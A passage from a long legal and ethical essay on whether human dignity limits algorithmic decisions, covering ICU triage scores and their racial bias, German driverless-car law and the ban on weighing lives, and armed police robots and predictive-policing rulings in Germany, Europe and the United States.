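The best-known score in intensive care is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It gives zero to four points for each of six organ systems, and a higher total means a greater risk of death. Many American crisis plans used it to rank patients during the pandemic. It appears to fit the German criterion well because it measures the acute illness and does not include race or disability.

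In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), Ashana and colleagues tested the SOFA score on 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of a common crisis plan, it wrongly excluded 9.4 per cent of all Black patients from the highest-priority group. A more elaborate score predicted deaths better but was biased in the same direction.

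One cause was SOFA's use of creatinine, a substance in the blood, to measure kidney failure. Chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, also raises creatinine. A patient whose kidneys have worked poorly for years can therefore receive points as if the kidneys had just failed. When the researchers left creatinine out of the score, the racial error became smaller. The same problem could affect disabled people whose normal test results differ from the average, although the study did not examine this.

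SOFA fails by the permitted standard itself, because it gives the wrong chance of short-term survival for one group. A hospital can look for such errors by comparing predicted with actual survival in each group. If the score gives 1,000 patients a 60 per cent chance of survival, about 600 should survive, and the proportion should be similar among Black and white patients.

The United Kingdom's transplant benefit score, used since 2018 to offer most livers from deceased donors, raises a different problem. It estimates how many more days a patient would live over the next five years with a transplant than without one, and gives priority to patients with the largest gain. Attia and colleagues, in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), modelled the score with data from 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged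 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures, but the median benefit score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger.

The two groups had almost the same predicted survival after a transplant. The gap arose because younger patients had a much longer predicted survival without one, 861 days against 263. The score also counts only the first five years, so the decades that a 30-year-old might gain make no difference. Because its designers chose such a short period, a method meant to maximise years of life disadvantaged younger patients. Supporters can point out that it directs livers to people who would soon die without them. Whether that is fair is a moral question that a more accurate prediction would not answer.

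Comparison with the British method also reveals an ambiguity in the German one. The German judges approved a criterion based on how likely a patient is to survive with intensive care, not on how much the bed improves the patient's chances. Suppose patient C would have a 70 per cent chance of survival with the bed and 50 per cent without it, while D would have 60 per cent with it and 5 per cent without it. C would get the bed under the approved criterion, and the expected number of survivors would be 0.75, compared with 1.1 if D got it. Doctors would probably avoid this result by deciding that C does not need intensive care yet, but a program that ranked everyone by their chance of survival with intensive care would not.

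### Tests of AI triage

Recent tests of language models, the technology behind chatbots, have found both inaccurate answers and answers influenced by the wrong factors. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical details, one neutral and 31 that placed the patient in a particular social group. The 1.7 million answers differed systematically with these descriptions. For example, the models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and urgent care more often for patients described as Black or homeless.

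In these cases the models could read the label directly and did not have to rely on a proxy. A hospital could remove such labels before using a model, but a doctor's notes often reveal the same facts in other words. The experiment covered emergency decisions in general and did not ask the models to allocate a last bed.

In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI that advises people on how urgently they need care. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, which produced 960 answers. The service underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of the emergencies. They found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender, though their results could not exclude one. But in borderline cases, the advice changed when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

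The two studies tested different systems, and newer versions may behave differently. A hospital would therefore have to repeat such tests on the exact version it uses. It would also have to test specifically for disability bias, because a model that treats people of different races alike may still give a patient lower priority for being unable to walk.

### May the software take the decision itself?

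The 2021 order leaves this question open. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote that the final responsibility for medical evaluations lies with the attending doctors because of their expertise and clinical experience. It listed this, along with the need for speed, among the practical features of hospitals that parliament must take into account, and did not derive it from dignity. If a program came to assess patients better than doctors do, an argument from expertise would no longer favour the doctors.

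The proposal to assign the bed by lottery tests the view that dignity requires a human to make the choice. A lottery involves no compassion or attention to anyone's situation, and a computer could run it. Yet its supporters recommend it as the method that respects patients most equally. If they are right, dignity does not always require a human to think about the patient before the choice is made. A defender of human choice could answer that people would still have decided to hold the lottery, but that answer would also justify a triage program, since people decide to install it.

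The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not prohibit triage software but lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with software that prioritizes ambulance dispatch. Because the list mentions emergency care and not intensive care, people may dispute whether it covers a program that assigns beds inside a hospital, although such a program may also count as high-risk under separate rules for medical devices. High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as health records, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This matters because nobody can check whether a program disadvantages disabled patients without knowing which patients are disabled.

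The Act does not specify which criterion hospitals must use. Even if a developer documented a program thoroughly, trained it on excellent data and put a doctor in charge of it, the program could still rank patients by how long they are expected to live. Under the 2021 order, a German legislature would have to prevent hospitals from using such a program in a way that disadvantages disabled patients.

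## What happened when the rule was written into law for driverless cars?

In July 2021 the German parliament turned part of the ban on ranking lives into a technical requirement. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a driverless car's accident-avoidance system must not weigh human lives by personal characteristics. The section leaves open whether the software may consider how many people are in danger. The law was based on the rules of an expert commission, which had not fully settled that question either.

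### The Ethics Commission's rules

Germany's transport ministry, then called BMVI, set up the commission in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission published twenty rules in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

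Several of the rules are meant to prevent terrible choices from arising. Cars should drive defensively, and the state should license them only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. If a collision is unavoidable, the software must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. The commission knew this rule could go wrong, for example if damage to a road tanker caused an oil spill. It still preferred a simple rule that engineers could implement.

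Rule 9 deals with choices between people:

- Any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, is "strictly prohibited".
- Nobody may offset one victim against another.
- Software that is designed in general terms so that fewer people get hurt "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

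The second and third points seem to contradict each other, and the commission tried to reconcile them by looking at what a programmer knows. Citing the 2006 aviation judgment, it refused to let anyone sacrifice one person to save several. But when a programmer writes the software, nobody knows who will be in an accident. A program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest at that time, including the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

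One weakness of the comparison is that Parliament also passed the aviation law before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. Most people are sometimes passengers and usually on the ground, so a policy of shooting might have lowered almost everyone's risk of dying in an attack. The judges still struck the law down, so not knowing the victims when a rule is made cannot be enough to justify it. The commission's remark that the software works with probabilities is a better argument, because shooting down a plane almost certainly kills everyone on board. But this difference shrinks as a crash gets closer and the software's predictions become more reliable.

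The members also could not agree on what should happen when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many will survive. They recommended further study.

### What section 1e requires

The Road Traffic Act is much older than driverless cars, as the date of Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) shows. Section 1e(2) requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. In translation, the system must be one that:

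- (a) is designed to avoid and reduce damage;
- (b) in the case of unavoidable alternative harm to different legal interests, takes account of their importance, with the protection of human life having the highest priority; and
- (c) in the case of an unavoidable alternative danger to human lives, provides for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

"Alternative" here means that the car can avoid one harm only by causing another. The English summary by the Library of Congress (2021) gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. The German text gives none, so the ban could also cover characteristics such as wealth or nationality. It is less clear whether the ban covers a cyclist's helmet, which is not obviously a personal characteristic, even though software that steered towards a cyclist because a helmet made survival more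 likely would penalise someone for being careful.

Parliament adopted only part of the commission's rules:

| Question | Ethics Commission (2017) | Section 1e(2), no. 2 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Do people come before property? | Yes | Human life has the highest priority |
| May age, sex or health count? | No | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| May numbers count? | No offsetting of victims, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Not addressed |
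| Must passengers give way to people outside? | They need not sacrifice themselves, but must not sacrifice uninvolved people | Not addressed |

The commission had also worried about who makes the decision. It imagined a driver on a mountain road who can either hit several children or drive over a cliff. A human driver may choose to die, but if the car drives over the cliff automatically, someone else has made that choice for the driver. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, used the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

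Parliament limited what the software may take into account, but Section 1e does not require a human to make the decision in an emergency. A technical supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function and approve certain manoeuvres, but need not watch the car constantly. If the supervisor proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the software must override the proposal and bring the car to a safe stop.

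### May the software count people?

Suppose a car's brakes fail, and it will hit three people if it stays in its lane or one if it swerves. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so clause (c) does not forbid software that steers toward the smaller group. Clause (a)'s duty to reduce damage might even support this. But parliament cannot permit what Article 1 of the Basic Law forbids, so a court could read the commission's ban on offsetting victims into the statute.

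The 2006 judgment does not decide the matter, because the state could always avoid killing the passengers by not shooting down their plane. A car without brakes has no such option. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes a similar case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway tram must hit either five people or one. Foot thought the driver was allowed to steer towards the one, because either choice breaks the duty not to kill.

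Someone who rejects counting lives could argue that the car should stay in its lane, since that is the closest thing to doing nothing. This rule is easy to program, and the car would never swerve into someone it would otherwise have missed, such as a bystander on the pavement. But the car would stay in its lane even if thirty people were in the way. The rule is also less neutral than it looks, because engineers choose it in advance, just as they would choose swerving.

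The commission had a different reason for caution. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later decide that the driver was not to blame. Kirchmair discusses an example that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. A railway official diverts a runaway freight wagon away from a crowded train, knowing it will kill three workers on a siding. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. But judging one official's culpability does not settle how a railway should instruct all its officials, or how a carmaker should program a whole fleet.

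Kirchmair would nevertheless prefer parliament to regulate these cases. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to minimise harm, and perhaps even to offset lives against one another. A defender of the German doctrine can accept that states must minimise harm but deny that they may use every means to do so. Kirchmair's complaint about the statute is harder to answer, because a manufacturer's software will still act in cases where parliament has given no instruction.

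### Why a survey cannot settle it

In the Moral Machine experiment, published in *Nature* in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked the public what driverless cars should do when an accident is unavoidable. According to Kirchmair, more than two million people took part online. In each scenario, participants chose the better of two outcomes. The possible victims included children, elderly people, doctors and homeless people, in groups of different sizes. Participants tended to favour saving more lives over fewer and young people over old ones.

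The online survey's preference for saving the young conflicts directly with section 1e, but this is no reason to change the law. Even a constitutional amendment cannot override the principles of Article 1, so a survey cannot either. An 80-year-old keeps an equal right to respect even if two million people would rather save someone younger. South Africa's judges likewise refused to defer to public opinion when they abolished the death penalty.

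People's preferences about how many lives to save are also less stable than the experiment might suggest. Kirchmair points out that many people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. The numbers are the same in both cases, so something else must matter too. A survey that varies mainly the number and type of victims can miss this.

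Kirchmair still thinks it would be wrong to ignore such studies. They are most useful where the constitution leaves parliament a choice. If Article 1 allows the software to count people, parliament may consider whether the public wants it to, but the survey cannot show that Article 1 allows it.

### How driving software handles risk

Driving software rarely has to choose between two certain deaths. In a typical design, sensors detect nearby people and vehicles, and the software predicts several paths that each of them might take. It then scores possible manoeuvres for the next few seconds. The score rises with the probability and severity of a collision, and usually also with discomfort and delay. The car follows the manoeuvre with the lowest score and repeats the calculation many times a second.

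A car designed this way does not need a separate program for dilemmas. The calculation that keeps it a little further from a cyclist also determines where it goes when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the car has a 90 per cent chance of hitting three people if it goes straight and a 90 per cent chance of hitting one if it swerves. The expected number of people hit is 2.7 if it goes straight and 0.9 if it swerves, so software that minimises this number will swerve, even without a rule for offsetting victims against each other. Engineers would have to add a restriction to prevent this, and section 1e does not clearly require one, so in practice the gap in the statute favours deciding by the number of victims.

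Clause (c) also creates a problem for software that predicts injuries accurately. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, so the software would give the elderly person more room. That seems desirable in normal traffic, but in an unavoidable crash the same prediction would direct the car towards the young person. The software would give both lives equal weight, and only its estimates of the danger to each would differ, but it would still be using a personal characteristic to choose between them.

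German law is apparently stricter on the road than in hospital, where the Federal Constitutional Court allows doctors to prefer the patient with the better chance of surviving the current illness. One possible justification is that doctors are choosing whom to rescue, whereas a car's programming determines whom it hits. To comply with clause (c), engineers may have to program the car to stop using the age-related estimate once a crash is unavoidable. The statute does not specify how likely a crash must be to count as unavoidable.

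A neural network that learns to drive from recorded examples may also learn to steer in ways that favor some people over others, even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. A tester could look for this by simulating the same accident many times and changing only the age of one pedestrian. If the car steers differently, its software is probably using age or something that stands in for it.

### Does spreading risk avoid the ban?

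Suppose that ten million times a year, a fleet's cars pass between a cyclist and a pedestrian on a traffic island. If the cars stay in the middle of the lane, they injure 40 cyclists and 10 pedestrians. If they keep slightly further from the cyclists, they injure 20 of each. The total falls from 50 to 40, but 10 more pedestrians are injured.

The engineers have not picked out any particular pedestrian, and the risk on each pass is only two in a million. On this basis, moving the cars is compatible with the aviation judgment, which allowed the state to weigh the risk that falling debris poses to bystanders. But the engineers can predict that the new position will injure more pedestrians over a year, much as an army can predict how many civilians a standing rule of engagement will kill.

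The commission's test was whether the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The result depends on what the cars' new position is compared with. If human drivers would injure 80 cyclists and 30 pedestrians on the same stretch of road, the new position reduces the risk to both groups, but unequally, by 75 per cent for cyclists and a third for pedestrians. Compared with driving in the middle of the lane, the new position increases the risk to pedestrians.

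Read literally, the test would rule out most safety improvements, because few of them help everyone equally. A more workable version would require only that nobody faces a greater risk than with human drivers. But a manufacturer could meet that standard by cutting its passengers' risk by 90 per cent and everyone else's by 1 per cent. This is less unfair to people who switch between driving, cycling and walking, but children and some disabled people cannot drive. A car that favours its passengers would put those who cannot drive at a disadvantage, even without recording anyone's age or disability.

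The commission itself could not entirely avoid comparing numbers. It would license driverless cars if they do less harm overall than human drivers, even though some of their victims would have survived with human drivers. It also likened accident-avoidance systems to airbags. A death caused by a faulty airbag remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to minimise the risk.

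Spreading risk is therefore compatible with the ban on ranking lives as long as the software gives equally serious injuries the same weight, whoever suffers them. A manufacturer breaks the ban in a way that is hard to notice if it gives less weight to people outside the car because they are old, disabled or poor, even if each decision moves the car by only a few centimetres. Parliament left open whether counting equally weighted injuries also violates dignity.

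Such a violation could be hard to prove. Section 1g requires a driverless car's owner to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, including position, speed and acceleration. The list does not expressly include the software's risk estimates or how it classified the people nearby, so an investigator might be able to establish that a car swerved without finding out why.

### Approvals and amendments in 2025 and 2026

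By spring 2026 the rule had hardly been put into practice. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, cites the Federal Motor Transport Authority as saying that on 27 April no vehicle in Germany had a regular operating permit at Level 4. At that level a car can drive itself under defined conditions without needing a human to take over. Many cities were running trials under separate test permits. In July, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia was offering free autonomous rides in Hamburg with safety operators on board (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026).

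The authority had approved two less automated Level 3 systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. These can drive on their own in certain situations, but the driver must take over when asked. The two companies made the only production cars approved to drive themselves in this way, and both announced in early 2026 that they were dropping the systems because of high costs and weak demand. Section 1e's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics does not apply to Level 3 cars, and the sections that do apply contain no such ban. Kirchmair notes, however, that moral dilemmas can arise even with driver-assistance systems.

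Recent amendments have dealt with matters other than the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. A 2025 regulation allows a person to take control of a vehicle remotely. In March 2026 the Deutscher Bundestag passed the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), whose subjects include digital driving licences, parking and test permits for autonomous vehicles. In late May the research service still described the ban as part of the law.

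To obtain a regular permit, a manufacturer must formally declare that its car meets the requirements of section 1e. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may then have to decide what qualifies as evidence that the software does not rank people, and whether software that counts people complies.

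## Does dignity limit armed police robots and predictive policing?

"AI-assisted policing" covers both robots that can injure or kill and software that searches police files or predicts crime. The law limits the two in different ways. Police who use force in peacetime must meet a stricter rule than soldiers in war, whether or not they use a robot. Data analysis mainly affects privacy, and even in Germany judges usually weigh privacy against other interests.

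### When police may kill

The European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the leading case on this test, the European Court of Human Rights held that it covers both deliberate killing and force that kills unintentionally.

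In March 1988, British special forces soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The soldiers fired when the suspects appeared to reach for a detonator. The suspects had no weapons or detonator, and the car contained no bomb, although the group had a large quantity of explosives in Spain.

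The judges found that the soldiers' own actions did not violate the right to life, because the soldiers honestly believed, with good reason, that they had to shoot. But by ten votes to nine, the court held that the United Kingdom had violated that right by how it ran the operation. The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border. They also made too little allowance for the possibility that they were wrong. The soldier who looked at the car had reported only a suspected bomb, but his colleagues heard that there definitely was one. Since the soldiers had been trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead, these errors made the killings almost unavoidable. The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was judging the operation with hindsight.

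The UN's Basic Principles on the use of firearms, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990, set a similar rule for police everywhere. As Human Rights Watch explains, officers may use firearms only in a few situations, chiefly against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may kill intentionally only when doing so is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles are not a treaty, but lawyers use them to decide which police killings are arbitrary.

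The absolute necessity test allows balancing. The judges in *McCann* asked whether the force was strictly proportionate to the aim of protecting people, so the size of the danger matters. Unlike the law of war, the test requires the danger to exist when force is used, so a police officer may not shoot a sleeping murderer.

### Heyns on police weapons

Christof Heyns, who objected to letting machines choose targets in war, saw further reasons for concern in policing. In a 2014 report to the United Nations, he pointed out that a state has a duty to protect the people it polices, which it does not owe to its enemies in the same way. Officers must therefore consider each case much more closely than soldiers must, including what the person in front of them intends. A man holding a knife may be about to attack someone or to put it down. Heyns doubted that software understood people well enough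 to choose the right amount of force.

This part of his argument depends on what machines can do. Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to read people as well as officers do. It adds that someone facing a robot may not know how to behave, and that the robot may mistake signs of fear for a threat. It also doubts that a weapon could talk a suspect into giving up. That point is weaker now that software can hold a fluent conversation, though an armed suspect may have little reason to trust a robot's promises.

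In a separate argument about dignity, Heyns wrote that using unmanned systems to deliver force would often seem like "adding insult to injury, and an affront to human dignity". His example was striking mineworkers, who could easily feel that the state was treating them as less than human even if the machine fired nothing lethal. Unlike his objection to autonomous weapons in war, this one also applies when an officer steers the drone and controls the trigger from a distance, because it concerns what the state expresses by sending a machine.

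In August 2012, South African police officers shot dead 34 people during a miners' strike at Marikana. A robot that fired only when someone's life was in danger might have killed fewer, which makes Marikana an awkward example for defenders of human policing. Amnesty International's *AI Submission to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) warns that autonomous weapons would depersonalise the use of force and weaken the community consent on which policing relies. This worry is plausible and does not depend on how a single confrontation ends, but it is more about the relationship between the police and the public than the dignity of the people the police injure.

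Human rights bodies have taken their strictest position on demonstrations. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, wrote that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee said in General Comment 37 that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Unlike the Committee's comment on the right to life, this one makes no exception for weapons that comply with the law, so it limits who may decide to use force, however accurate the machine is. It is not binding either, and the sentence does not cover rubber bullets or ordinary arrests.

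### Force decided in advance

The Geneva Academy study *Defending the Boundary* derives a broader limit from the absolute necessity test. It argues that police must judge each use of force when it happens, whereas an automatic weapon carries out a decision that someone made earlier. The European Court of Human Rights has never ruled on an autonomous police robot, so the study relies on older cases about borders and minefields.

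The most striking case concerns East Germany, which installed mines along its border to stop people from fleeing to the West. Some hung on the fence and exploded when someone touched a trip-wire. In 2001 the court condemned these devices for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", but it also condemned the orders given to human guards to stop escapes by any means, and objected that the whole system served to imprison a population. The case is therefore weak evidence that an automatic weapon would be unlawful if it served a legitimate purpose.

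A later case suggests that it might not be. A Turkish boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg when he followed his sheep into a minefield around a security forces' station. The court did not reject the government's claim that the mines protected its personnel, but it held that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life because a fence and warning signs were not enough to keep villagers out of a minefield on their own grazing land.

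Two cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus support the study better. The court held that soldiers must assess whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even when someone has entered a forbidden area and ignored a warning, and even when they suspect that the person is armed. A sentry gun that fired at everyone who crossed a line would skip that assessment, as would a guard ordered to shoot everyone who crossed it.

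The study adds that an officer under attack may have to kill in self-defence, but a robot has no life to defend. If police can send a robot into a building without risking anyone, they may have to let the suspect destroy the robot rather than shoot. This would make the rules on force stricter for robots than for officers, even if a human controlled the robot.

But the argument does not cover danger to other people, and Heyns described a case in which an automatic shot might be acceptable. A hostage-taker shows his face for a fraction of a second, too briefly for a sniper to react, but police could program a weapon to recognise him and fire. The Geneva Academy study leaves this possibility open if people supervise the weapon constantly and can be sure that it will not shoot his brother, or a hostage whom he has forced to hold a gun. The officers have then already judged that this man must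 be shot now, and the software only times the shot. Absolute necessity thus rules out most autonomous police weapons because they cannot make the required assessment, not because a machine's involvement is always degrading.

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot five police officers dead in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, the police attached explosives to a bomb disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and killed him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) identifies this as the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot.

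People made every decision in Dallas, so a rule that a human must choose the target would not have prevented the killing. The German aviation judgment would not clearly forbid it either, because Johnson was responsible for the attack and could have surrendered. The difficult legal question is whether the killing was necessary. The police said that any other method would have exposed officers to grave danger. Under the European test, which does not apply in Texas, a court would ask why the police could not have kept waiting or sent the robot in with something less deadly than a bomb.

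San Francisco considered a general policy six years later, because a California law requires local politicians to approve their police force's military equipment. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police kill with remote-controlled robots if lives were in imminent danger, other options were inadequate and senior officers authorised it. After protests, the board reversed its decision the following week and barred lethal use while it reconsidered the policy.

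The policy did not let software choose whom to kill, and it resembled the ordinary rule on police firearms. Opponents still called the machines "killer robots", a name campaigners had popularized for autonomous weapons. They had better grounds for fearing that officers would find it easier to kill from a distance, or would stop looking for alternatives once a robot was available.

### Armed police machines in 2026

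Armed police drones are still unusual, and the known plans mostly involve weapons that are not meant to kill. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a drone that could fire one. Most of Axon's ethics board resigned in protest. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the company then paused the programme. Former board members later recommended that a human should always decide whether a drone uses force. They also called for accuracy and safety standards, and for approval from local lawmakers.

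Police use of a weapon that isn't meant to kill must still pass the strict necessity test that the European Court of Human Rights applied to a slap in *Bouyid*, and an electric shock from a drone is much worse than a slap. In Europe, dignity is therefore most likely to limit police robots through this existing rule on when officers may use force, which applies equally to an officer holding a Taser.

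In the United States, the limits depend largely on local policy. New Orleans adopted a drone manual in February 2024 that prohibited any weapons. In April 2026 a police captain told the city council that the department's drones were unarmed, and in June the council voted 4–3 to expand the programme in the French Quarter. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that, around the same time, the department's website carried a revised manual that allowed armed drones with the superintendent's written permission. The revised manual seems to have been a draft, but it shows how easily a department can remove a ban that exists only in its own rules.

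The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants legislators to act before police adopt armed drones and robots. Guariglia (2026) warns in both *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* and *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans have no legal protection against these machines. This claim is too sweeping, since a 2015 North Dakota law, for example, forbids lethal weapons on police drones, though not Tasers or pepper spray. The EFF would also ban less-lethal weapons and prohibit police from buying armed machines. Its proposal covers remote-controlled and autonomous robots alike, so it goes further than requiring human control.

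Most police drones only watch. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026), which raises concerns about surveillance, reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies, including fire departments, had overcome an obstacle to sending drones to emergencies. Some drones may help avoid a killing. Heyns objected that unmanned systems generally do not allow police to capture someone, but in June 2026 *Officer* magazine's *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) described how Sacramento County sheriff's deputies used a magnet on a drone to take a suspect's weapon.

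### Why police may analyse data but not bug every conversation

German law shows that a right can be based partly on dignity and still be weighed against other interests. The right to informational self-determination gives people some control over their personal data. Judges derive it from the general freedom in Article 2 of the Basic Law and the guarantee of dignity in Article 1. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) held that whenever police use software to analyse stored data, they interfere with this right for everyone whose data the software uses.

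The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them together. Both laws allowed this when it was necessary to prevent certain serious crimes. Hesse's police used a platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used their power. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) names the American company Palantir as the supplier of the software.

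The judges treated this right as one that can be limited, despite its link to dignity. If it were absolute, they would have had to forbid the software altogether. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that they applied the usual proportionality test. Preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the software was suitable for it. The software was also necessary, because police could not find the same connections equally well by less intrusive means. The laws failed only at the last step, because they allowed too much interference on too little evidence.

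The judges set out a sliding scale for that step. Police may use software that can build a detailed picture of someone's life only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if facts already point to an identifiable danger. Where the law restricts the data and methods, police may act on weaker grounds. If the software only locates dangerous places and produces no information about individuals, it may be enough that police respect the purposes for which they collected the data. The interference becomes more serious if the software makes more errors, is more likely to discriminate, or links people in ways that are hard to retrace.

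The two laws had hardly any limits of this kind. Police could have used self-learning systems to look for statistical anomalies or predict which individuals were dangerous, and a wrong result could have turned innocent people into suspects. The judges assessed what the laws permitted, so the states could not defend them by arguing that such technology was unavailable. The judges declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

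The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) held in its judgment on hidden microphones that the core of private life may not be balanced against other interests. This core includes the expression of innermost feelings and sexuality, and many conversations with family members or other close confidants. Officers must normally presume that a suspect's conversation with his wife at home belongs to it, and stop listening unless there are specific signs that the two will talk about a crime.

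The core does not cover everything that people say in private. If a suspect tells his wife where he buried the murder weapon, the police may use his words, but they may not use his telling her that he has felt worthless for years, even though this might explain his motive. The rule seems to classify conversations by subject, since talk of a particular crime falls outside the core whatever the crime is. But the judges also said that it matters how far a subject affects other people or the common good, so critics have some reason to suspect that the state's interests influence what counts as private.

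In the same judgment, the court came close to requiring a human presence. It said that dignity may rule out recording a home by automatic means alone, so that someone can stop the surveillance at any time. The reason is that a tape recorder cannot detect when a conversation becomes intimate. That reason would be weaker if software could recognise such moments and stop recording before capturing them.

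### The dispute over Palantir

The 2023 judgment set out how the German states could write a lawful statute, and some soon began to do so. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised to take it into account in a new legal basis for his state's analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). In July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, brought a constitutional complaint against the Bavarian rules. That year, Baden-Württemberg passed a law allowing such analysis after its police had signed a contract with Palantir, and the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, considered Palantir's software for the federal police.

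Much of this dispute is about whether German police should depend on an American company for sensitive work. That is a reasonable political concern, but a German supplier could sell equally intrusive software. Under the 2023 judgment, the legal questions are which data the police may combine, how they may analyse them and what must have happened beforehand. All three are subject to balancing.

### Predicting what a particular person will do

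The European Union uses a ban instead of balancing for one kind of prediction. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble bases this on the presumption of innocence and says people should be "judged on their actual behaviour". It lists nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car among the factors that cannot support a prediction on their own. It also cites respect for human dignity as one of several reasons for the Act's prohibitions in general.

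The ban has no exception for a program that is very accurate or prevents very serious crimes, so in form it resembles an absolute limit. Unlike Article 1 of the Basic Law, however, it is ordinary legislation that the EU's legislators can change. The word "solely" also makes it narrow. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A developer might therefore try to avoid the ban by adding a minor fact, such as a past contact with a suspect, to what is really a profile. Software that predicts burglaries by street usually falls outside the ban too, because it does not assess individuals.

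American courts have been more willing to accept risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had referred to a score from a program called COMPAS, which rated him a high risk. The program's manufacturer kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check the score, and that using it meant judging him as a member of a group.

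The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to see such scores but not to rely on them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing a score must also carry warnings, including one that the score describes groups of offenders and not a particular person. The restriction is difficult to enforce, because a judge who has read "high risk" cannot simply forget it. The case concerned due process, not dignity. The court decided how much a prediction may contribute to a sentence for a crime that Loomis had admitted, while the AI Act deals with people who may have committed no crime.

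### Can a profile turn someone into an attacker?

The 2006 aviation judgment allows the state to kill hijackers because they are responsible for an attack they could stop. If police acted on a prediction rather than an attack, they would need some other basis for treating the person as responsible.

A program that predicts shootings can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 200 of a city's million residents will shoot someone in the coming year, and that a program correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It will list 180 future attackers and 9,998 other people, so fewer than 2 in every 100 people on the list will shoot anyone. Police could reasonably offer help to people on the list, but it would be absurd to treat each of them as a gunman.

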